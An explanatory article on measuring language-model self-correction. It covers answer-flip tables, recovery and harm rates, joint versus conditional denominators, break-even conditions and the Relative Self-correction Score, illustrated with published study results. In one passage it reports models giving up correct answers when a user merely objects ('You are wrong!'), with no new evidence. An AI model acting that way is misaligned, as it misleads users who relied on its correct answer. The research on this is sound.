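# Measuring self-correction in language models: answer-flip rates and over-correction

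## What a self-correction test records

Self-correction means having a large language model (the text-generating system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) review its answer to a question and then answer again. The idea is appealing because it takes only one more request, with no new training or human checker. The second answer may fix a slip in arithmetic, but it may also replace a right answer with a wrong one. To find out whether the review is worthwhile, researchers count both kinds of change by repeating a simple experiment over hundreds or thousands of questions.

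### One trial from start to finish

A trial begins with a question whose correct answer the experimenter already has. Many studies use GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems with 1,319 questions in its test set. The model's first response gives the initial answer. The experimenter then asks the same model to review that response. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study on which much later work builds, used the prompt "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer". After the model wrote its critique, the experimenters asked it to use the critique to improve its answer. The last answer the model gives is the revised answer. The experimenter extracts the final number or option letter from both responses and marks both against the same reference.

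Three of their transcripts, all from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, show a wrong answer corrected, a right answer made wrong, and a right answer kept. In the first, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not turn up. Bags cost $2 each. The model discounted the absent guests twice, first subtracting a quarter and then multiplying by 0.75, and answered $18. On review it dropped the second discount and gave the correct answer, $24. In the second, Terry eats two yogurts a day, which are sold at four for $5, and the model had to work out what he spends in 30 days. It correctly answered $75. On review it claimed to find a mistake, counted 15 days' worth of spending instead of 30, and changed its answer to $37.50. In the third, a problem about sheep, the model correctly answered 260. When asked to review, it apologised for its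 mistake, but then repeated the same calculation and got 260 again. Because the marking compares only final answers, this trial counts as a correct answer kept.

Experimenters vary what happens between the initial answer and the revised answer they record. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) skipped the separate critique for logic problems and word games, where the model went straight from one answer to the other, but kept it for harder reasoning questions. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) studied 29 open-weight models and had some of them reply with either KEEP and the old answer or CHANGE and a new one. A fixed rule then decided which answer counted. Under such a rule, the revised answer can differ from the last thing the model wrote, so a report has to state the rule.

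The review request should also not add information about the task that was missing from the original question, because that would give the second answer an advantage unrelated to reviewing. Huang and colleagues found this fault in a reported success of Self-Refine, an early method in which a model critiques and rewrites its own output. The task was to write text using 20 to 30 given words, and the score was the share of those words that appeared. The first prompt did not make clear that all of them had to appear, but the model was later asked which ones were missing. Review raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 81.8% without review.

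### The four outcomes

Each of the two answers is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows how often each occurred in one of Zhang's runs, in which Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus answered all 1,319 GSM8K questions and then reviewed its answers. Zhang reports the totals and the flips in each direction; the remaining cells are calculated by subtraction.

| | Revised answer correct | Revised answer wrong | Total |
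|---|---|---|---|
| **Initial answer correct** | Correct kept: 1,189 | Correct spoiled (harmful flip): 31 | 1,220 |
| **Initial answer wrong** | Wrong repaired (helpful flip): 27 | Wrong still wrong: 72 | 99 |
| **Total** | 1,216 | 103 | 1,319 |

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses different names for the same cells. It calls a model confident when it keeps a correct answer, unconfident when it changes a correct answer to a wrong one, critical when it corrects a wrong answer, and stubborn when the answer stays wrong. The label "stubborn" is a little misleading, because that cell also includes cases where the model replaces one wrong answer with another. These cases can be distinguished from unchanged answers only by comparing the text of the two answers.

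Four measures summarise the table. Initial accuracy (A0) is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly the first time, which is 1,220 of 1,319, or 92.5%. Revised accuracy (A1) is the same share after the review, 92.2%. The recovery rate (c) is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects on review, 27 of 99. The harm rate (h) is the share of initially correct answers that it changes to wrong ones, 31 of 1,220. The table's row and column totals are enough to calculate A0 and A1, but c and h also require the counts in its individual cells.

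Suppose an experimenter had published only the edges. A reader would see accuracy slip from 92.5% to 92.2% and conclude that the review had done next to nothing, when in fact 58 questions had changed sides. The two totals establish only that harmful flips outnumbered helpful ones by four. They fit a run with four harmful flips and no helpful ones. They fit equally well a run in which the model repaired all 99 of its errors and spoiled 103 correct answers, which would be a very strange model indeed. To rule such possibilities in or out, the experimenter has to log both answers to each question and keep them linked. (This particular run needs a caveat of its own. Zhang capped the length of the model's reasoning, and about half of the initial responses hit the cap, so the counts describe answers drawn from reasoning that was often incomplete.)

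An unchanged total also doesn't show how many answers flipped. OLMo-3-7B, another model in Zhang's study, got 533 GSM8K questions right before review and 533 after. Those totals are consistent with anything from no flips to 533 in each direction. The paired records contained no flips. The model explicitly chose KEEP on 869 questions, and the experimenter's rule for choosing between answers defaulted to KEEP on 432 more. A good part of the stability therefore came from that rule rather than the model's judgement.

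Each revised answer (A1) must also come from the model's review of the initial answer (A0) it is paired with. Many experiments let a model choose its words partly at random, so two separate runs over the same questions will produce some different answers even without a review. If A0 comes from one run and A1 from the review of another, they are not a pair, and nobody can reconstruct the pairs afterwards. For every question, a usable log holds an identifier, the initial answer the model reviewed, the revised answer, and the mark for each answer.

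### Where the review gets its information

"Self-correction" covers several procedures that test different abilities. The critical survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for any method that has language models refine a model's responses during inference, with or without outside help. It groups these methods largely by the source of the feedback.

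In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews its own initial answer with no tools, retrieved documents or hints about whether that answer was right. The trials above use this setting.

In externally informed revision, the model gets new information, such as an error message from running its program in a code interpreter or search results about a claim. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that revision works when such feedback is reliable. This provides little evidence about intrinsic self-correction, because the model relies largely on the interpreter or the search results to detect that something is wrong, which is the hard part.

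Oracle-guided revision uses the true answer. This was explicit in one experiment with Reflexion, a 2023 method, where the model received feedback based on whether its response matched the reference. It was less obvious in RCI, a prompting method from the same year, which used the reference to decide when to stop. Answers that were already correct were never reviewed, so the "correct spoiled" cell is always empty. The harm rate is therefore zero whatever the model would have done, and every repair counts as a net gain. When Huang and colleagues repeated this kind of procedure, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. These gains are large, but the procedure requires the true answers, and an experimenter who already has them doesn't need the model's. Kamoi and colleagues call such set-ups unrealistic and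 object in particular that RCI's procedure ignores the harm done by changing correct answers.

A user's objection suggests that the answer is wrong, whereas a neutral request for review does not. The two are easy to confuse because an objection may also contain no new facts. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, compared them on a model trained to predict the products of chemical reactions. After a neutral request to review, the fully trained model was right 41.1% of the time. Its accuracy was 9.2 points lower when it was told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, likewise study replies to "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" as responses to a challenge. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) also distinguishes giving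 up a correct answer under pushback that contains no new information from correcting a wrong one in light of evidence. In that work, the model receives pushback where it was right and evidence where it was wrong. A self-correction test sends the same request in both cases because the experimenter is not supposed to reveal whether the answer was right.

The distinction is less clear than these definitions suggest. Asking a model to "find problems with your answer" implies that there are problems, and the model could reasonably take this as a hint that its answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues also tried a more neutral wording, telling the model that its answer might be either correct or incorrect.

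### Where the count came from

Educational researchers sorted answer changes in this way long before language models existed. Since the 1920s, they have studied students who change their answers in multiple-choice exams. Kim (2019), in *Partial Identification of Answer Reviewing Effects in Multiple-Choice Exams*, lists the same four types as the table above, labelled by whether the first and final answers were right or wrong.

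Much of that work tested the common advice to stick with one's first instinct. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues report that about three in four students expect changing answers to lower their scores. They examined the exam papers of 1,561 psychology students at the University of Illinois and found 3,291 changes, of which 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong and 23% from one wrong answer to another. In *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005), Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz and Dale Miller had proposed that people hold this mistaken belief because changing a right answer to a wrong one provokes more "if only" regret than failing to fix a wrong one, so they remember it better.

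The pattern holds in larger samples. *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination* (Ouyang, Harik and colleagues, 2019) used computer logs from 27,830 candidates for a US medical licence. In one hour-long block, the average candidate returned to 16 questions and changed only 1.4 answers, with about three changes from wrong to right for every two from right to wrong. The one published study that had found answer-changing harmful relied on a faulty analysis, as the researchers later acknowledged.

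These findings don't imply that a language model should review its answers. Students choose which questions to reopen, presumably the ones they doubt, while a model in a self-correction test has to review every answer, including those there was good reason to leave alone. The Illinois percentages are also shares of the changes made, so recovery and harm rates can't be calculated from them without knowing how many answers were initially right and wrong. Kim also points out that an unchanged answer on an ordinary answer sheet is ambiguous, because the student may have reconsidered it and kept it or may never have looked at it again. The model experiment removes this ambiguity because a review request follows every initial answer.

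Researchers began counting language models' answer changes in 2023. The first reports on self-review had mostly compared overall scores before and after review, and found that scores rose. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the model no longer had the true answers to guide it. To see why, they sorted the outcomes by direction: correct to incorrect, incorrect to correct, incorrect to a different incorrect answer, and no change. The gains reported with true answers had depended on preventing changes from correct to incorrect. Huang and colleagues concluded that a model reviewing alone would have to learn to prevent these changes itself.

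## Rates of helpful and harmful answer changes

Answer changes are counted as helpful or harmful flips, depending on their direction. Researchers convert these counts to rates to compare models or studies, but they use different denominators. Some divide by the total number of questions in the test. Others use rates such as the recovery rate, which divides helpful flips by the number of initially wrong answers, and the harm rate, which divides harmful flips by the number of initially correct answers. The resulting percentages can differ several-fold, and readers sometimes need to do a little arithmetic to work out which kind a paper reports.

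### Two ways to divide the same count

The four rates are:

- joint harmful rate = harmful flips ÷ all questions
- harm rate (h) = harmful flips ÷ initially correct answers
- joint helpful rate = helpful flips ÷ all questions
- recovery rate (c) = helpful flips ÷ initially wrong answers

The joint harmful rate is the probability that a question picked at random has a correct initial answer and a wrong revised one. The harm rate is the probability that the revised answer is wrong given that the initial answer was correct, which makes it a conditional rate. Initial accuracy (A0) converts one kind into the other:

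- joint harmful rate = A0 × h
- joint helpful rate = (1 − A0) × c

If a company has its chatbot review every answer before a user sees it, the joint harmful rate measures how many users are worse off as a result. At 3.3%, about 33 in every thousand users get a wrong answer when the chatbot already had the right one. The harm rate measures how likely a correct answer is to become wrong when the model reviews it. A developer would use the harm rate to judge whether the model can identify its own correct answers, or to estimate the effect of review on easier questions, where more of the initial answers are right. A model that is rarely right can have a low joint harmful rate because it has few correct answers to change.

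### Forty-four spoiled answers in two models

In Zhang's study, two models each changed 44 correct answers to wrong ones on the 1,319 GSM8K questions. They were Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on worked reasoning from its much larger R1 model.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|
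| Correct kept | 186 | 1,005 |
| Correct spoiled (harmful flips) | 44 | 44 |
| Wrong repaired (helpful flips) | 381 | 130 |
| Wrong still wrong | 708 | 140 |
| All questions | 1,319 | 1,319 |

The joint harmful rate is 44 ÷ 1,319, or 3.3%, for both. On that number alone the two models look equally safe.

Llama began with 186 + 44 = 230 correct answers and changed 44 of them to wrong ones, a harm rate of 19.1%. The DeepSeek model began with 1,005 + 44 = 1,049 correct answers and also changed 44 to wrong ones, a harm rate of 4.2%. Zhang's 95% intervals, calculated by resampling the counts, are 14.2% to 24.3% for Llama and 3.0% to 5.5% for the DeepSeek model, so the gap is too wide to be an accident of which questions were in the test.

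Which model has the higher rate of helpful flips depends on the denominator. Llama's joint helpful rate is 381 ÷ 1,319, or 28.9%, against 130 ÷ 1,319, or 9.9%, for the DeepSeek model. But Llama started with 381 + 708 = 1,089 wrong answers, and the DeepSeek model with only 130 + 140 = 270. The recovery rate, which is the share of those wrong answers that the model corrected, is 381 ÷ 1,089, or 35.0%, for Llama and 130 ÷ 270, or 48.1%, for the DeepSeek model.

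Llama's figures need some caution because its initial accuracy in this run was only 17.4% (230 of 1,319). *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured 84.4% for the same model on the same test, and *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured about 82% on a smaller sample. Other models also started very low in Zhang's GSM8K runs, including Qwen2.5-7B at 21.7%, so the low scores probably come from how the runs obtained or read the first answers. In the OLMo-3-7B run, for instance, Zhang limited answers to 256 tokens (word fragments), which leaves little room for a worked solution. If the runs are the cause, many of Llama's 381 repairs were on problems it could have solved the first time under normal conditions, and its recovery rate is weak evidence of its ability to find mistakes. Its harm rate is based on 230 answers that may not be typical of what it usually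 gets right.

Even without this problem, the two harm rates come from different sets of questions, because each model is judged only on the questions it initially got right. The DeepSeek model's 1,049 questions presumably include harder ones that Llama missed. A stricter comparison would use only the questions that both models initially answered correctly. Difficulty can affect these rates. In *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), both conditional rates varied with how deeply the operations in an arithmetic problem were nested, though the model in that experiment was shown another model's solution before it answered again.

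### The same rates under other names

Papers rarely use the same names for these rates, and their definitions don't always make the denominator clear. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced SCoRe, a training method that rewards a model for improving on its first attempt. They write the helpful rate as a delta with the superscript i→c (incorrect to correct) and the harmful rate as a delta with c→i. They define the helpful rate as the "fraction of problems" that the model gets wrong at first and right on its second try, which could mean a fraction of all problems or only of those it first got wrong.

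The SCoRe results show that the two deltas are joint rates, which can be subtracted because they share a denominator. Before SCoRe training, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% after self-correction. The deltas were 4.6% and 15.8%, and their difference exactly matches the loss of 11.2 points. If they had been conditional rates, the loss would have been only 6.1 points (47.4% of 4.6 minus 52.6% of 15.8). Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) adopt the notation in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, and their figures are also consistent with joint rates. With a simple review prompt, their small model had deltas of 1.4% and 0.6% and gained 0.8 points.

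Stav and colleagues also report joint rates, labelled W2C (wrong to correct) and C2W (correct to wrong). They give all four outcomes as percentages of the whole test set, so readers can work out the conditional rates themselves. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, C2W was 13.25% on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 8.5% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Review seems to have done more damage on BBEH. But Haiku initially got 35% of the BBEH questions right and only 11% of the expert ones. Dividing by those figures gives harm rates of 37.9% on BBEH and 77.3% on the expert questions, where the model abandoned more than three-quarters of its correct answers. (With so few right, some of them may have been lucky guesses.)

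The other papers use conditional rates but differ somewhat in what they count. The models that Ma and colleagues trained can check their work and try again several times within one response. Their incorrect-to-correct rate (ICR) and correct-to-incorrect rate (CIR) compare only the first and last attempts, so an answer that goes from right to wrong and back to right counts as unchanged.

Yang and colleagues define a Critique Score, which is the recovery rate, and a Confidence Level, which is the share of correct answers that stay correct. The harm rate is 100% minus the Confidence Level, so a Confidence Level of 91.7% means a harm rate of 8.3%. Both measures use the probability that the model answers each question correctly instead of a single pair of answers, so a question the model gets right half the time counts as half correct and half wrong.

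Tie and colleagues built a benchmark called CorrectBench. They sorted a model's responses into a wrong pool and a right pool, then measured a correction rate on the wrong pool and a misjudgment rate on the right pool. Both rates are therefore conditional on whether the initial response was right. Converting them to joint rates also requires the model's initial accuracy, since the relative sizes of the pools may not match the proportions of wrong and right responses on the original test.

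Reitich applies the terms "correction rate" and "corruption rate" to any step that changes an answer, including steps in which a second model supplies information. According to Reitich, these are the same quantities as the error correction rate and error introduction rate that Aofan Liu and Jingxiang Meng defined in 2026.

| Source | Name for repairs | Name for spoiled answers | Divided by | In terms of c and h |
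|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | RecoveryRate | HarmRate | Initially wrong; initially correct | c; h |
| Kumar and colleagues, Cho and colleagues | Δ (i→c) | Δ (c→i) | All questions | (1 − A0) × c; A0 × h |
| Stav and colleagues | W2C | C2W | All questions | (1 − A0) × c; A0 × h |
| Ma and colleagues | ICR | CIR | First attempt wrong; first attempt correct | c; h |
| Yang and colleagues | Critique Score | Confidence Level (counts answers kept) | Initially wrong; initially correct | c; 1 − h |
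| Tie and colleagues | Correction rate | Misjudgment rate | Wrong pool; right pool | c; h |
| Liu and Meng | Error correction rate | Error introduction rate | Initially wrong; initially correct | c; h |
| Reitich | Correction rate (c) | Corruption rate (γ) | Initially wrong; initially correct | c; h |

Zhang uses both kinds of rate, reporting conditional rates for individual models and plotting joint rates, labeled as such, when comparing review prompts.

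### A misreading from mixed denominators

Kumar and colleagues mix conditional and joint rates in a single sentence. They write that SCoRe raised the rate at which the model fixes incorrect answers from 9.5% to 14.5%, and cut "the proportion of correct answers it changes" from 15.8% to 1.4%. The first pair of figures is conditional: after training, the model had 200 wrong answers out of 500 and corrected 29 of them, or 14.5%. The second pair is the joint harmful rate from their results table, although the wording describes a conditional harm rate.

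Converted back to counts, the percentages mean that the model changed 79 of its 263 correct answers to incorrect ones before training, a harm rate of 30.0%. After training, it did so for 7 of 300, or 2.3%. The harm rate therefore fell by nearly 28 points, and the sentence understates the method's effect by implying a drop of 14.

It also makes the untrained model look safer than it was. Someone comparing 15.8% with 9.5% would conclude that a correct answer was 1.7 times as likely to be spoiled as a wrong answer was to be repaired. With the right denominators, it was about three times as likely: 30.0% against 9.7%. (The repaired answers were 23 of 237, which comes to 9.7%, slightly above the printed 9.5%.)

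Comparing a joint harmful rate with a recovery rate always understates harm relative to recovery, because the joint rate is the harm rate multiplied by A0, which can only shrink it. The distortion is largest for models that are rarely right. In Llama's GSM8K run, the recovery rate of 35.0% is more than ten times the joint harmful rate of 3.3%, but less than twice the harm rate of 19.1%.

### When a rate is undefined

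A conditional rate is undefined when its denominator is zero. This happens to the recovery rate when all of a model's first answers are right, and to the harm rate when they are all wrong. In both cases, the corresponding joint rate is still defined and equals zero.

Writing 0% for an undefined recovery rate would suggest that the model tried to fix its mistakes and failed. In Reitich's test, for example, Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 small Python tasks, and 357 of them passed their tests. The model then revised only those 357, and 28 stopped working. The harm rate is 28 ÷ 357, or 7.8%, but the recovery rate is undefined because the model never revised a broken program. The joint harmful rate for all 960 tasks can still be calculated as 28 ÷ 960, or 2.9%, because a program that already fails cannot be made to fail by revision.

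This can also happen partway through an experiment. When Stav and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview a set of logic puzzles, a single review raised its accuracy from 97% to 100%. A second review of those answers could have had a harm rate but no recovery rate, because there were no wrong answers left to correct.

Very small denominators cause a milder version of the problem. Reitich steadies such estimates by adding half a flip to the count and one answer to the denominator. This formula would give 50% when there are no answers at all, so Reitich reports the rate as undefined in that case. In one group of 91 questions, where a second model chose among candidate answers, three initial answers were wrong and none was repaired. The raw recovery rate is 0%, but the adjusted one is 0.5 ÷ 4, or 12.5%. None of the group's 88 correct answers was spoiled, and the adjustment raises the harm rate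 only from 0% to 0.6%.

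## What a net accuracy gain hides

The net gain from self-correction is revised accuracy minus initial accuracy, A1 − A0. It depends on the recovery rate, the harm rate and the initial accuracy. Two models with the same recovery and harm rates can therefore get opposite results, with one gaining accuracy and the other losing it because it started with more correct answers that revision could make wrong.

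### From two rates to one number

With h for the harm rate and c for the recovery rate, revised accuracy is the sum of the correct answers the model kept and the wrong answers it repaired:

A1 = A0 × (1 − h) + (1 − A0) × c

Subtracting A0 from both sides gives the net gain:

A1 − A0 = (1 − A0) × c − A0 × h

The two terms on the right are the joint helpful rate and the joint harmful rate. Yang and colleagues published the first equation in 2024 in their own notation, and Zhang and Reitich both use the second. Any set of paired answers satisfies it exactly, because both sides count the same answers in a different order, so it doesn't predict how models behave.

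Review raises accuracy when the first term is larger than the second. Dividing both by 1 − A0 gives the break-even condition, which Liu and Meng also derived independently of Reitich:

c > h × A0 ÷ (1 − A0)

The multiplier A0 ÷ (1 − A0) is the number of initially correct answers for every initially wrong one. It is 3 at 75% initial accuracy, so the recovery rate must be more than three times the harm rate for accuracy to rise. At 95%, the multiplier is 19. The table shows the recovery rate needed by a model that changes 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and what its net gain would be if it corrected 30% of its wrong answers.

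| Initial accuracy | Multiplier | Recovery rate needed to break even (h = 5%) | Net gain (c = 30%, h = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5% | +12.5 points |
| 75% | 3 | 15% | +3.75 points |
| 90% | 9 | 45% | −1.5 points |
| 95% | 19 | 95% | −3.25 points |
| 99% | 99 | Impossible (495%) | −4.65 points |

The rates in the last column are the same in every row. On 2,000 questions, the model at 75% starts with 500 wrong answers and 1,500 right ones, so it repairs 150 and spoils 75. The model at 95% starts with 100 wrong answers and 1,900 right ones, so it repairs 30 and spoils 95. At these rates, the net gain turns negative once initial accuracy passes c ÷ (c + h), or 85.7%. Reitich points out that at 95% initial accuracy, even repairing every error can't make up for a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%.

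This happens with real models too. In Yang and colleagues' GSM8K tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo changed 3.2% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and Meta's much smaller Llama3-8B changed 8.3%. Yet GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, while Llama's rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. Llama corrected more of its errors, 44.9% against 23.9%. But GPT-4 Turbo would have had to correct about 47% of its errors to keep its accuracy from falling, so even Llama's rate would have left it slightly less accurate than before.

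The assumption that both rates stay fixed as accuracy rises may not hold, because stronger models may be worse at repairing their remaining errors. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and had each model check the solutions it had got wrong, without telling it they were wrong. DeepSeek-Chat, which solved 94.0% of the problems at first, repaired 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%). GPT-3.5, at 66.4%, repaired 45 of 168 (26.8%), and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, at 70.4%, repaired 43 of 148 (29.1%). Li's explanation is that a strong model makes fewer arithmetic slips, so a larger share of its remaining errors are misreadings of the problem, which are harder to fix. This is plausible, but Li had the models classify their own errors. The difference in repair rates is also uncertain, because DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors. The 95% interval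 for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates.

Li didn't send correct answers for review, so there are no harm rates for these models. The break-even condition still gives the most harm each model could do without losing accuracy. DeepSeek-Chat could spoil 5 of its 470 correct answers, or 1.1%, and GPT-3.5 could spoil 45 of 332, or 13.6%. If DeepSeek-Chat had repaired errors at GPT-3.5's rate, it could have spoiled about 8 of 470, or 1.7%. Most of the gap between the two allowances therefore comes from initial accuracy rather than repair rate.

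### Harm inside a gain, repair inside a loss

A model can make a large net gain while spoiling many correct answers. In Zhang's study, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K but spoiled 19.1% of the answers it had right. A small net loss can also conceal many repairs. On BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, the larger Llama-3.1-70B got 2,921 right before review and 2,884 after, a loss of 1.1 points. It repaired 122 wrong answers and spoiled 159 correct ones.

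Llama-3.1-70B's recovery rate was 122 ÷ 349, or 35.0%, the same to one decimal place as Llama-3.1-8B's on GSM8K. Its harm rate was 159 ÷ 2,921, or 5.4%, less than a third of the smaller model's. The larger model did at least as well on both rates, yet it lost accuracy while the smaller one gained 25.5 points. The net changes differ because Llama-3.1-70B began with more than eight correct answers for every wrong one, while Llama-3.1-8B began with almost five wrong answers for every correct one.

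The tasks are too different for these results to show which model is better. On a yes-or-no question, switching away from a wrong answer always produces the right one, so wrong answers are easier to fix than in arithmetic. Still, Llama-3.1-70B switched its wrong answers more than six times as often as its right ones, which would be very unlikely if it switched at random.

Reitich reports a starker pair of results. Llama 3.2 and a Mistral model each solved the same 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading the other's worked solutions. This was not self-correction, because the second attempt drew on another model's work, but the changes in the answers can be counted the same way.

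| | Llama 3.2, after reading Mistral's solutions | Mistral, after reading Llama 3.2's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Initially correct | 419 | 173 |
| Initially wrong | 81 | 327 |
| Wrong repaired | 32 (39.5%) | 263 (80.4%) |
| Correct spoiled | 114 (27.2%) | 10 (5.8%) |
| Accuracy before and after | 83.8% to 67.4% | 34.6% to 85.2% |

Llama 3.2 lost 16.4 points and Mistral gained 50.6. Part of the difference comes from the rates, as expected given that Mistral was reading a better solver's work, and the rest comes from the starting accuracy. The identity can separate the two. With Llama 3.2's rates but Mistral's initial accuracy of 34.6%, the 16.4-point loss becomes a 16.4-point gain (the match is a coincidence). With Mistral's rates and Llama 3.2's initial accuracy of 83.8%, the gain is about 8 points. Mistral's rates therefore produce a gain at either starting accuracy, while Llama 3.2's produce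 one only at the lower. This calculation assumes that the rates don't change with initial accuracy, which Reitich's other experiments give some reason to doubt.

### What two totals can establish

Many published results give only accuracy before and after review. In the best-known example, from 2023, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 randomly chosen GSM8K questions. It got 191 right at first and 183 after one round of review. This result and similar falls in other models did much to persuade researchers that language models could not correct their own reasoning. The August 2023 version of GPT-4 is long out of date, but its score is a good test of how much one can learn from totals alone.

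Huang and colleagues sorted answer changes by direction, but only using the answers given after a second round. For the first round, Reitich calculated the possible counts from the totals. GPT-4 had eight fewer correct answers after that round, so harmful flips outnumbered helpful ones by eight. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 corrected between 0 and 9 answers and therefore spoiled between 8 and 17.

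At one end of these ten possibilities, GPT-4 fixes none of its mistakes and changes 4.2% of its correct answers to wrong ones. At the other, it fixes every mistake but spoils 8.9% of its correct answers. The totals therefore narrow the harm rate to a range of about five points but leave the recovery rate anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The harm rate is this well constrained only because GPT-4 made so few errors. Huang and colleagues also tested Llama-2, an older Meta model, on 200 GSM8K questions, and its number of correct answers fell from 124 to 87 after review. By the same method, Llama-2 could have repaired 0 to 76 wrong answers and spoiled 37 to 113 correct ones, so its harm rate could be anywhere from 30% to 91%. Review clearly lowered Llama-2's accuracy, but we can't tell from the totals whether it abandoned correct answers sometimes or almost always.

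In Huang and colleagues' oracle-guided run, GPT-4 rose from 191 correct answers to 195. Those totals alone would fit several combinations of flips, but this procedure never revises a correct answer, so GPT-4 must have corrected exactly four of its nine errors.

An estimate of 12 spoiled answers in the unguided run would be unreliable because it assumes that GPT-4 made the same four repairs there. GPT-4 had up to two rounds to repair each error in the guided run, and separate runs can also produce different answers.

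Some oracle-guided tests still allow harmful flips. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes one in which the experimenters tell the model whether its first answer was right or wrong. The model could still change an answer it has been told is correct, so the numbers of correct answers before and after review don't determine how many answers flipped each way. The study therefore reports both a recovery rate and a retention rate, which is the share of correct answers that the model keeps. All five models tested were more accurate with this feedback than with unguided review, by margins ranging from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 points for GPT-4o.

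### A score adjusted for initial accuracy

Since the net gain depends so much on initial accuracy, one remedy is to adjust for it. Yang and colleagues proposed the Relative Self-correction Score (RSS) so that they could compare models like GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B with a single number. It measures where revised accuracy falls between the lowest and highest values they consider plausible, given the model's initial accuracy:

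RSS = (A1 − A0²) ÷ (2A0 − 2A0²)

A score of 0 is the bottom of that range and 1 is the top. The score is 0.5 when accuracy doesn't change.

The range depends on an assumption about the two rates. Yang and colleagues reason that a question the model has already answered correctly is probably easy for it, so it should do better than its average on a second attempt. A question it got wrong is probably hard, so it should do worse. This means c ≤ A0 ≤ 1 − h. In the worst case under this assumption, the model corrects none of its wrong answers and keeps only a share A0 of its correct ones, for a revised accuracy of A0². In the best case, it keeps every correct answer and corrects a share A0 of its wrong ones, for a revised accuracy of 2A0 − A0².

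A little algebra puts the formula in a more revealing form:

RSS = 0.5 + (A1 − A0) ÷ (2 × A0 × (1 − A0))

This score is the net gain on a different scale. The denominator is smallest when initial accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, so a two-point gain counts for more at 95% than at 60%. That is a reasonable way to account for limited room to improve. But the score still depends only on A0 and A1, so any combination of flips that gives the same two values gives the same score. It therefore can't measure over-correction, as three models from Yang and colleagues' BoolQ tests show.

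| Model | Accuracy before and after | Recovery rate | Harm rate | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-7B-Chat | 57.8% to 57.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.495 |
| Deepseek-67B-Chat | 69.8% to 69.8% | 23.4% | 10.1% | 0.500 |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 76.3% to 76.4% | 49.3% | 15.3% | 0.501 |

All three score about 0.5. Deepseek-7B almost never changes whether an answer is right. Llama3-70B corrects half of its wrong answers but changes about one in seven of its correct answers to wrong ones, and these newly wrong answers account for nearly 12% of all the questions in the test. Yang and colleagues also report the two rates separately and offer the score as an overall summary.

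The score can also fall outside its intended range. In Zhang's GSM8K run, Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.4% to 43.0%, which gives an RSS of about 1.39. The formula assumes that a model right 17.4% of the time will repair at most 17.4% of its errors, which puts the highest plausible revised accuracy at 31.8%. Llama repaired 35.0% of its errors. A second attempt can go much better than the first when the first score is as doubtful as this one.

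At the other end, GPT-4 scored 0.03 in Huang and colleagues' test after one round of review and about −0.26 after the second, when its accuracy had dropped to 89.0%. A negative score means that the model kept less than A0 of its correct answers, in this case less than 95.5%. For a strong model, the assumption means that the harm rate never exceeds the initial error rate, and there is no obvious reason why it couldn't.

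Yang and colleagues write that their experiments support the assumption, but their results include an exception. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-4 Turbo initially answered 85.0% of questions correctly and kept only 81.7% of those correct answers. It still scored 0.20, between 0 and 1, because it also corrected 52.9% of its errors. A score in that range is therefore not evidence that the assumption holds.

### When the net gain is the right criterion

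The net gain is still enough to make some decisions. Suppose a company must have a model review either all of its answers or none, and every wrong answer is equally harmful. The company should choose the policy that leaves fewer wrong answers, and the sign of the net gain shows which one does. Knowing the separate rates wouldn't change the decision, because a user who gets a wrong answer is no worse off if an unseen earlier draft was right. If the company refused to have Llama-3.1-8B review its GSM8K answers because of the 44 correct answers it would spoil, 381 wrong answers would go unfixed.

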